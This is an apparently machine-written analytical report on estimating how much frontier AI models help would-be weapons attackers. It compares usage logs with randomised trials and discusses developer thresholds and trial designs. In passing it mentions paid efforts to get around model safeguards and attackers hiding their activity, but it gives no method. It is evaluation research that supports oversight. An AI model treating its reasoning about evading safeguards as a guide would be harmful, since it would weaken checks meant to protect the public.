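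Ruling out dangerous uplift requires an upper bound, but it is not always clear whether observational records overstate or understate uplift. If people turn to AI mainly when they are struggling, the records understate uplift and provide only a lower bound. The direction of the bias may also differ between groups, for instance if the heaviest users are the keenest people among experts but the struggling ones among novices.

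### Defending an assumption about AI users

A trial can contradict these assumptions but can't confirm them. Suppose the records overstate uplift by 30 points for novices and are accurate for experts. A trial of 150 people, half of them novices, would reject the assumption that the error is constant only about 47% of the time. A trial can also show that the error changes more steeply than the researcher assumed, but it can't show that the error stays within the assumed limit everywhere. It can't test the assumption at all outside the range of people it enrolled. If nobody in the trial has more than four years of experience, two error functions that agree up to four years predict the same trial data, however much they differ at ten.

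Agreement among many observational estimates also does not show that their shared bias is small. Wu and colleagues considered a researcher who estimates both the average bias and its spread from many such studies and one trial. Her estimate of the effect is the same as the trial's, but her calculated uncertainty is smaller, which makes her overconfident. They propose calibration studies, which measure bias where the true effect is known to be zero. For AI, one candidate is a study of how future users performed on tasks before they had access to it.

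Other defences depend on knowing how confounding arises. If the share of trained people differs by at most 20 percentage points between users and non-users, and training raises unaided success by at most 50 points, then training can bias the estimate from the records by at most 10 points. A survey of users and non-users could support the first limit, and tests of unaided people could support the second. The researcher would still need to allow for motivation and anything else the records lack. Even the 10 points from training exceed the 150-person trial's standard error, so under Chen and colleagues' rule this limit would not justify pooling.

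Smoothness is harder to defend because success may jump at a skill threshold. For example, AI instructions might be useless to anyone who can't yet carry out a basic laboratory technique. The assumption concerns Δ(x), the true effect minus the records' estimate, so a jump in uplift cancels out if the estimate includes the same jump. It remains in Δ(x) if the researcher fitted a smooth curve to the records and missed the jump.

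Confounding can also change sharply at the threshold. Suppose nobody below it succeeds without AI. If AI helps motivated and unmotivated people equally, motivation can't bias the records for this group. Above the threshold, suppose motivation raises unaided success by 50 percentage points, and the share of motivated people is 60 points higher among AI users than among non-users. The records then overstate uplift by 30 points. A researcher who measured this bias in skilled volunteers and subtracted it from the estimate for novices would turn an accurate 20 points into −10, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't help novices.

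If she knows where the threshold is, she can estimate a separate correction on each side. If the error is constant within each side and each has 75 participants, the two corrections would have standard errors of about 11 points. She can also recruit across the whole range to avoid extrapolating. If half of the 150 participants were novices and half had ten years of experience, the correction at ten years would have a standard error of about 11 points, instead of the 56 points from extending a line. Neither approach works for malicious intent, because she would have to extrapolate to attackers from volunteers without that intent.

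## What past comparisons of trials and observational studies show

A researcher who can't defend an assumption about one set of records can look instead at how well the same method has done before. If analysts have repeatedly estimated uplift from logs, and trials have measured the same uplift, the researcher can use the past errors to estimate a probable range for the error in the next estimate. This range applies to an average and is not a guarantee for every kind of user, so it doesn't conflict with Fawkes and colleagues' theorem. Researchers in other fields have been collecting pairs of observational and trial estimates since the 1980s.

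### Job training and a lucky match

The National Supported Work programme provided up to 12 months of job training to Americans with very poor employment prospects, and assigned places by lottery. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the programme to test the statistical methods of the day. He kept the trained group but replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys. The experimental estimate of the gain in annual earnings was $851 for women and $886 for men. The estimates using the survey groups varied widely and were often large and negative.

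Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, report that men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000. Dehejia and Wahba (1999) got much closer to the experimental result by using only survey members who resembled the trained men. Their analysis was limited to men in the trial whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the experimental gain was $1,794.

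Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with nine methods that adjust for recorded differences between the groups. For that subset and the larger survey, all nine gave positive estimates, several of them close to $1,794. But the same methods also estimated a large negative effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. This failed placebo test suggests that the groups still differed in unrecorded ways. With the other survey, after Imbens and Xu restricted both groups to comparable people, the methods gave similar estimates, but these were negative, while the experiment's estimate was $306. The methods also failed on LaLonde's original sample of men.

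The conditional effects differed even where the average effects matched. In the experimental data, the estimated gain for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817. In the survey comparison, it ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 and was negative for more than a quarter of the trained men. Dropping people without close counterparts brought the two sets of estimates closer, but the survey's range was still about twice as wide. A method's good record on averages is therefore weak evidence that it can be used to identify who gains most.

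### Drug trials and the question they ask

Hormone therapy is the best-known case in medicine of observational studies conflicting with a randomised trial. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women on combined hormone therapy had 34% less coronary heart disease than other women (95% interval 16% to 47% less). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative trial, with over 16,000 women, found 29% more coronary heart disease in women on the therapy (2% to 63% more).

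Confounding may not explain all of this. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, a common explanation is that the observational studies compared periods on and off treatment, while the trial compared women who started treatment with women who took a placebo. If a treatment causes harm early, the women still taking it years later are mostly those it didn't harm. Comparing current AI users with non-users has the same problem if the people AI didn't help have already stopped using it. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* adds that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and that the risk may differ for younger women.

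*Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) therefore reanalysed one of the observational studies using the trial's design. In this method, called target trial emulation, researchers write down a trial's rules on who can join, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts, then apply those rules to the observational records.

Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, emulated 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes. In 75% of the pairs, the trial and emulation estimates differed by no more than 1.96 standard errors, which passes the falsification test described earlier. In 66%, the emulation's estimate was inside the trial's confidence interval.

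Agreement by these measures can mean very little. One trial, PRONOUNCE, stopped early with a hazard ratio (the rate of an event with one treatment divided by the rate with the other) of 1.28 and an interval so wide, from 0.59 to 2.79, that almost any emulation would have agreed with it. The correlation across all pairs was 0.82, but it ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying pairs Wang and Schneeweiss removed.

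The emulations did best when they could reproduce the trial's design from the records. Among the 16 closest emulations, 88% were within 1.96 standard errors of the trial, compared with 69% of the others. One of the worst mismatches was for a lung disease treatment, where the hazard ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the emulation. The trial made patients stop their existing maintenance therapy when it began, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care. Some uplift trials similarly take AI away from people who rely on it, so they may measure the short-term disruption of losing AI as well as the benefit of having it.

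Wang and Schneeweiss decided what counted as a close emulation after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the difference. However, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found the same pattern in 106 pairs, some of them from the earlier project. The emulation was within 1.96 standard errors of the trial in 79% of all pairs and in 87% of those with close emulations. On average, emulations gave ratios only 3% lower than the trials did, with an interval from 8% lower to 3% higher. But in 17% of pairs the two results differed by a factor of more than about 1.4.

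These records may still be too favourable, because nearly all the researchers emulating a trial could look up the trial's result. Only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had a public protocol, and researchers may not publish emulations that fail. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 16 observational studies that were published before the corresponding trials and markedly overstated the benefits of treatment.

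Predicting the results of trials before they finish is a fairer test. According to slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), four of six such predictions were within two standard errors of the eventual result. One of the two failures was in a study that the team had classed as a close emulation of the trial.

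### Advertising logs beside 663 experiments

The closest parallel to AI usage logs comes from advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 663 experiments at Facebook, with a median size of about 7.3 million users. Facebook randomly chose which users could see a campaign's adverts, and about 77% of those users saw one. To imitate an analyst who had no experimental data, the researchers set aside the control group and compared users who had seen the advert with eligible users who had not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics, including Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond.

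They measured lift, the percentage increase in an action, such as buying something, among people who saw the advert. The table gives the median for three types of action.

| Action | Experiment | Matching | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

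Matching compares people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the advert. The machine learning method also predicts who would have acted without seeing it. Both methods usually improved on a simple comparison of people who saw the advert with people who didn't, but even the machine learning method, the better of the two, gave an estimate significantly different from the experiment's in 75% of 1,673 comparisons.

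The errors also varied so much that subtracting the typical error from every estimate would still have left most estimates far off. For one group of final-step outcomes, the median lift in the experiments was 3.7%, while the middle half of the machine learning estimates ran from −62% to 41%.

Gordon and colleagues think the errors come from the data, not the models. Facebook uses an auction to choose which advert each user sees, but doesn't keep all the information that determines the winner. Errors tended to be smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers, actions that few people would have taken anyway, and adverts that many eligible users had not seen.

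Unlike Facebook's logs, AI logs usually leave out non-users and often don't show the outcome. But Facebook's system is designed to show adverts to people who are likely to respond, so confounding may be stronger there than among people who choose to use AI. The advertising studies show that adjusting for thousands of recorded characteristics may not remove confounding, but because of these differences, an analyst can't assume that estimates from AI logs also overstate effects about fivefold.

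A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025) points out that many decisions depend only on who gains most, or on whether an effect exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if uplift exceeds 15 points, and the true uplift is 20. An estimate of 50 from the logs would still lead to the right decision, but an estimate of 10 would lead to the wrong one, even though its error is smaller.

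### From past errors to a range

To use such a record, a researcher has to assume that the new study's bias is exchangeable with the past ones. This means that if someone shuffled all the biases, including the new one, nothing known in advance would suggest which was the new one. If the biases also follow a normal distribution, k past pairs with mean bias b and standard deviation s give a 95% range for the next bias of

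b ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is the usual multiplier for a small sample (2.26 for ten pairs). The 1 under the root is there because the new study has its own bias, and the 1/k because the researcher has only estimated the mean.

Suppose logs have overstated uplift by 12 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new set of logs gives an estimate of 40 points. The best estimate of the true uplift is 28 points, and the range around it depends on the number of past pairs of log and trial estimates.

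| Past pairs | Range for the bias | Range for the true uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −38 to 62 | −22 to 78 |
| 5 | −18 to 42 | −2 to 58 |
| 10 | −12 to 36 | 4 to 52 |
| 30 | −9 to 33 | 7 to 49 |

With unlimited pairs, the range would still extend 19.6 points either way, whereas the trial of 150 people in the running example gave an interval that extended only 16. In this example, one small trial of the right people and tasks gives a narrower range than any number of past comparisons could. The record of past comparisons is most useful when no trial is possible, or for setting the maximum bias that some correction methods require.

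The calculation treats past biases as known, but they are measured with error. If each past trial had 150 participants and a standard error of 8 points, chance alone would produce a spread of 8 points in the measured biases. With ten such pairs of a trial and an observational study, a measured spread of 10 points is compatible with a true spread anywhere from zero to about 16, so small trials are poor evidence of how much the biases vary, as well as a poor check on a new observational estimate.

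Emulations of drug trials can be far off individually even when their average error is almost zero. Wang and Schneeweiss found a mean difference of 0.01 between the logarithms of the trial and emulation results, with 95% limits from −0.38 to 0.39. If a new emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.80, those limits would put the trial's result between about 0.55 and 1.18, so the drug could nearly halve the risk or raise it by 18%. The hormone therapy studies differed from the trial result by 0.67 on this scale, well outside the limits. They also used a different design, so the errors of careful emulations don't indicate how large theirs would be.

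Wang and Schneeweiss developed a procedure based on the same idea, which they call "benchmark, expand, calibrate". They emulate a finished trial, use the same methods to study a new group of patients or a new use of the drug, and then correct the new estimate for the error they found in the first. In their slides, they describe inferring the second error from the first as an untestable assumption.

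One example used the error found for the injected form of a diabetes drug to correct the estimate for the pill. Two ways of analysing the same records gave small errors in opposite directions for the injection. One analysis slightly overstated the injection's effect but slightly understated the pill's, so the correction lowered an estimate that was already too low.

### Why the next bias may be different

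For AI misuse, the new bias would be easy to tell apart from past ones, partly because there are few past ones. Neither Anthropic's nor METR's transcript study included a randomised trial of the same tasks, so neither provides a trial estimate to compare with the observational one.

A researcher can calculate how many past pairs of log and trial estimates she needs without assuming that the gaps between them are normally distributed. If the new gap is exchangeable with k past ones, the chance that it is the most extreme in a given direction is at most 1/(k + 1), leaving ties aside. She therefore needs 19 pairs to say with 95% confidence that logs will not understate uplift by more than they ever have before. Collecting them would take more than nine years at METR's proposed pace of one trial every six months. Including several models in each trial would help less than it seems, because the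 pairs would share participants and tasks, and their biases would tend to be similar.

By the time a researcher had 19 pairs, the oldest would cover models that nobody used any more. The users would have changed too. For instance, if more untrained people had started using AI, training would confound the logs less, and the same method would overstate uplift by less. She could use only recent pairs, but then she might have only three or four and a range too wide to be useful.

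AI assistance also differs from the treatments for which observational studies have best matched trials. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational interventions from their review because these depend on context and are hard to standardise or measure in ordinary settings. Helping a novice through a laboratory procedure is more like teaching than like prescribing a drug.

The most serious difference is that no trial can enrol attackers, so all the measured biases would come from volunteers. Capable attackers may hide their activity or spread it over several platforms, which would make logs understate their uplift even if logs overstate everyone else's. Suppose the logs give an uplift of 40 points for attackers and the true figure is 60. The upper end of the range is 52 with ten pairs and 49 with 30, so adding pairs from volunteers narrows the range but moves its upper end further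 from the truth.

A record of log-based estimates paired with trial results would be better suited to estimating uplift for ordinary users on harmless tasks in the months between trials. Researchers could build one by registering each estimate before the trial's result is known, keeping the method fixed, and publishing the estimates that fail to match, as drug researchers have begun to do.

For attackers, a researcher can still calculate how large a bias would change her decision, which is how Wang and Schneeweiss test the robustness of their corrections. If the estimate of attackers' uplift from logs is 5 points and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 20, the estimate would have to be at least 15 points too low to change her decision. Under the ten-pair record above, the chance of that is about 1.5% if the bias for attackers comes from the same distribution as the bias for volunteers.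 Adding more pairs from volunteers wouldn't test that assumption.

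## Whether the impossibility carries over to frontier models

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much it could help people who want to do harm. The theorem by Fawkes and colleagues limits that judgement only if the judgement depends on uplift for every kind of user, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it does.

### Rare users and missing skills

The case for applying the theorem has four premises. One is that decisions about misuse depend on how much a model helps a very small number of people. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in a million would attempt an attack. If the model raises those 100 people's chance of success by 50 percentage points, there will be about 50 more successful attacks, but the average uplift across all users will be only 0.00005 percentage points, which no trial of ordinary users could detect.

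Another premise is that uplift may be concentrated in a few people. A project with several steps fails if any step fails, so AI can help most when someone lacks just one skill. Suppose a project has five independent steps. A skilled person has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 5% chance at the fifth, so she finishes the project about 3% of the time. If AI raises her chance at the weak step to 60%, she finishes 39% of the time, a gain of 36 points. A novice with a 5% chance at every step would finish only 0.03% of the time even if AI raised all five chances to 20%.

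Some evidence suggests that skill matters in this way. When Anthropic had experts and non-experts test Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model made mistakes such as getting quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

The argument also assumes that trials can't recruit the relevant people. Volunteers may have the same degrees as attackers, but they differ in intent, and probably in how much time and money they will spend and how much risk they will accept. Finally, there is no known limit on how sharply uplift varies with skill, resources or intent. Without such a limit, a trial can't show that a low estimate holds for everyone, and the estimate may be wrong for attackers in particular.

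Even without the theorem, a trial with no attackers can't validate an estimate of attackers' uplift, however smoothly uplift varies among volunteers. The theorem adds a separate difficulty, which would remain even if attackers gained exactly as much from AI as volunteers with the same recorded characteristics.

The premise about sharp variation is the easiest to dispute. In the five-step example, raising the skilled person's unaided chance at the weak step from 5% to 15% reduces her uplift gradually, from 36 points to 30. A researcher who measured people's ability at each step could use a model like this to argue for a limit on how fast uplift changes. The argument would depend on the researcher having identified the right steps, and it would not cover intent.

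AI agents may also make uplift depend less on the user's skill. In the follow-up to RAND's cybersecurity trial, an agent given simple prompts solved challenges that people using chatbots had failed. If a novice gets the same result as an expert by typing the same prompt, the novice's uplift is close to the agent's success rate, and researchers can estimate it by testing the agent alone. Concentrated uplift is therefore a more plausible concern in laboratory work, where people still carry out the steps themselves, than in cyberattacks.

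### One decision for a whole model

The main argument against applying the theorem is that developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, rather than deciding separately for each user, and the extra harm depends on average uplift. If every successful attack did equal harm, the extra harm would be proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by their average uplift. A tiny group of attackers can barely change that average, and a large enough trial can validate an estimate of the average for the population it samples. Researchers can also group people by coarse characteristics. Grouping them by whether they have a science degree and whether they have worked in a laboratory gives four groups, which is too few for the theorem to apply.

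Existing thresholds refer to broad groups of people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees, to make and use them. A higher threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities.

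However, the wording doesn't specify whether a model has to help the average member of a group or only some members. Suppose AI takes 2% of STEM graduates from certain failure to certain success and does nothing for the rest. Average uplift is then 2 percentage points, which is too small for most trials to detect. A developer who looked only at the average might reasonably call that uplift small, even though 200,000 people in a population of 10 million graduates would gain a dangerous ability.

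The assumption that every success does equal harm is also doubtful. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point for 99% of attackers, who would each cause 1 unit of harm if they succeeded, and by 50 points for the other 1%, who would each cause 1,000 units. The small group then accounts for 99.8% of the extra expected harm. Even if only the average uplift matters, a trial measures it among volunteers rather than among attackers, as would be needed.

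So the theorem applies to the claim that no kind of STEM graduate gains much, but it doesn't prevent a developer from validating a claim about the average STEM graduate. The first claim is closer to what people usually want to know when they ask whether a model is safe to release.

### Limits that come before the theorem

A more practical view is that the theorem hardly matters yet, because trials run into other limits first. With 75 people per arm, they can't reliably validate even an estimate of average uplift to within 10 points. They also include no attackers, and the model they test is often out of date before the results appear.

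The pace of releases makes this last problem severe. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out in between, so there was a new version about every ten weeks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks in 2025, but two new models came out during it, and the results didn't appear until 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. This makes the estimate easier to interpret, but it also means the estimate is for an old model.

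A finding of dangerous uplift stays valid for longer than a finding of none. If a 2025 model gave novices dangerous uplift, a more capable successor without stronger safeguards almost certainly does too, but the successor might do so even if the 2025 model didn't. However, once free tools are as good as the model in the trial, that model's uplift over what people already have falls to zero, although the danger remains. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

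Testing several models in one trial would help researchers predict what the next one will do. Anthropic's virology trial partly did this, with average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent (*Section 2*). But a forecast based on such a trend can't rule out a sudden jump with the next model.

The practical view is right about which limits matter most today, but the theorem already affects how to spend a research budget. More money would pay for larger trials, and continuous recruitment would shorten the wait for results, but even with 10,000 volunteers and an up-to-date model, a developer couldn't validate a low estimate for every kind of user. Recruiting more volunteers improves the estimate of the average, but evidence about how uplift varies between people has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of which steps stop people and why.

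### Ruling uplift in and ruling it out

A developer can conclude that a model gives dangerous uplift just by rejecting a low estimate for one group, but ruling out dangerous uplift requires an upper limit on uplift for everyone who might misuse the model.

Suppose a trial has 75 people per arm, and 60% succeed with AI compared with 20% without. The one-sided 95% lower limit for average uplift is 28 points. However sharply uplift varies, some participants must have gained at least that much, because an average can't exceed the highest value in the group.

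If 20% succeed in both arms, the upper limit for average uplift is about 11 points. Even with an average of exactly zero, some people could gain a lot if AI misled others.

AI companies' decisions reflect this asymmetry. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep its standard safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which meant ruling out dangerous uplift. In 2025 it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. By September 2026, it was treating Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower biological threshold, while acknowledging that it was difficult to be fully confident either way.

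A developer that assumes the worst about a model no longer needs an upper limit on its uplift, but does need one on the uplift people can get despite the safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will. Part of the argument is that users can't reliably get around the safeguards, which Anthropic tests by paying people to find ways around them. Like a falsification test, this can reveal a weakness, but a month without a successful attempt doesn't show that nobody could succeed. Here too, a few unusually skilled people could make a reassuring estimate wrong.

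Anthropic still rules out the higher threshold, on evidence from small panels. When three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for a model comparable to a world-leading expert. But even if the three chemists were a random sample of their profession, their ratings would be compatible with up to 63% of chemists giving a 4. Anthropic also reports weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and few new ideas. These observed weaknesses are better evidence than the ratings because they help explain why a team would fail.

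Anthropic made a similar decision about its next model, concluding that it didn't cross the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, agrees but asks what number would have meant that it did. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

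The participants were guessing how they would have done without AI, which the developers in METR's study misjudged. Turning these guesses into an uplift estimate would require a comparison group. The low feasibility scores are more relevant to ruling out that the threshold has been reached, but they only describe the work of people filling 32 places across two exercises, and the threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do.

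The same Anthropic policy does set numerical thresholds for automated AI research. One test is whether progress has doubled in speed, and another is whether models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The biological thresholds have no equivalent numbers. The system card for Mythos 5.1 sets marks for some automated tests, such as 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Passing these marks raises concern about the lower threshold, but the company doesn't say what result would rule out the higher one.

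OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable thresholds in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "high" biological threshold at meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred instead to additional expected harm at a severe scale from actors with low to medium resources. Expected harm is harder to put an upper limit on than a success rate, because one very rare disaster can account for most of it.

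Developers can sometimes rule out uplift by comparing models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and noted that it was less capable than the company's frontier models. If a stronger model stays below a threshold, a weaker one probably does too. This avoids running a trial for every release, but it depends on a sound upper limit on the stronger model's uplift, and on the weaker model not being better at any dangerous task.

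### Novices or experts

Researchers also disagree about whose uplift to measure. One argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them. If one adult in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a country with 200 million adults and 200,000 biology PhDs would have about 200 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would have the PhD. To contribute as much risk as the novices, the biologists would need about 1,000 times as much uplift per person. In the five-step example, the skilled person's uplift was about 1,100 times the novice's, so the two groups would contribute about the same risk.

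Some people prefer to study experts because some past attackers had scientific expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some expertise can also use a new capability before novices can, so trials of experts may give an earlier warning.

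Whether novices or skilled people gain more from AI depends on the task. On the easiest attack in RAND's trial, novices gained more than technical participants, perhaps because the technical participants already had a good chance of succeeding without AI. On a task that nearly everyone fails, people close to success may gain most. Results from novices on an easy task are therefore weak evidence of how much experts would gain on a hard one.

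Trials for Anthropic's two thresholds need different participants. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR observes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so Anthropic's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or accelerate experts. MCNAIR wants the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

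For novel weapons, the policy defines the threshold by whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A direct test would compare a team that has the model with a team that has the expert, instead of the usual comparison between people with and without AI. If the first team does as well, the model has replaced the expert. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this definition leaves out other ways AI could help develop such weapons. For example, a model might let existing experts work much faster.

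Anthropic has run a similar exercise on a defensive problem. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

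Five teams are too few for a statistical test of that conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten, so a trial this small can't show a significant difference at the 5% level. Finding no significant difference is therefore no evidence that the teams were equal. The result is more useful for showing that at least one generalist team with AI could outperform a specialist team on this task.

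Experts are scarce and vary widely, so large trials with separate groups will rarely be possible. It may be better for each expert to do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If experts' results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many people for the same precision. It works best when experts already know the basic methods, because less of what they learn from the first task will then help them with the second. Researchers would also need to check beforehand that the paired tasks are equally hard.

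### Designs that would change the answer

Recording the same personal characteristics in trials and logs would be an inexpensive improvement. Trials usually record education and laboratory experience, while logs mostly contain what people typed. Without shared characteristics, a researcher can't tell whether users in the logs resemble the volunteers. Anthropic could collect them from the organisations that apply to its verification programmes, which give approved biomedical and cybersecurity researchers access to Mythos. Researchers could then compare trials and logs within groups of similar people, but they still wouldn't know users' intent, and attackers could lie or go elsewhere. Many innocent people would also have to give personal information, so researchers should collect only what the comparison requires and restrict who can see it.

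Trials can also keep full logs of how participants use AI, and researchers could give these transcripts to the AI judge that estimates uplift from ordinary use. If the judge's estimate for the participants is 30 points and the randomised estimate is 10, the judge has overstated uplift by about 20 points, apart from chance error. Differences between volunteers and ordinary users can't explain the gap, because both estimates are for the same people doing the same tasks. However, the judge may make different errors on transcripts from people who disguise what they are doing. Participants would have to consent to the logging, and researchers couldn't publish transcripts that contained dangerous details.

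AI companies could go further and randomise access among legitimate users. For example, a company could approve 2,000 researchers for a programme, admit half of them by lottery, and admit the rest three months later. If about 45% of the first group and 35% of the second reached a chosen research goal within those three months, the company could reliably validate an estimate of average uplift to within about 6 points. Where colleagues are likely to share access, the guidelines for AI trials recommend randomising whole teams, which reduces precision. A company could also randomise a single feature, such as a reminder to upload photographs of an experiment, but this would measure the effect of the feature rather than the model.

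This design would provide large samples, current models and real work, which laboratory trials lack. Researchers would still learn little about attackers, because the company would approve only people it trusted, and they would be doing useful research. Delaying access could also hold up medical work, though a short delay is easier to justify if the company can't admit everyone at once. Randomly weakening safeguards for the public would be unacceptable because it could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5, the publicly available version of that model, could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

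Stating margins in advance would make any of these designs more credible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, reports state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. For an uplift trial, a developer might commit to adding safeguards unless the upper limit for novices was below 5 points. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about which number matters and prevent the developer from choosing a lenient margin after seeing the result.

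A margin can't make a small trial precise, and it may be hard to defend. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In its later review, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its methods couldn't confidently predict such a buffer and it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Publishing detailed test conditions could also help people with bad intentions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement.

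Researchers could also recruit a larger number of skilled participants than a random sample would contain. If 5% of the people eligible for a trial have advanced laboratory skills, a random sample of 150 will include about seven or eight of them. At the success rates in the running example, the standard error for their uplift would be about 36 points. Recruiting 75 of them would reduce it to about 11 points. Researchers could still estimate the average for the whole eligible population by giving each skilled person less weight, though that estimate would be less precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

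This would provide evidence about people who may be one skill short of success, and it would extend the range of people the trial covers towards the most capable attackers. It would not show how much intent matters, and it could still miss smaller groups with much higher uplift. It would also be riskier than a trial of novices, because it would give practice with an unrestricted model to people more able to misuse it. Harmless proxy tasks and background checks reduce that risk, but the checks also exclude the applicants who most resemble attackers.
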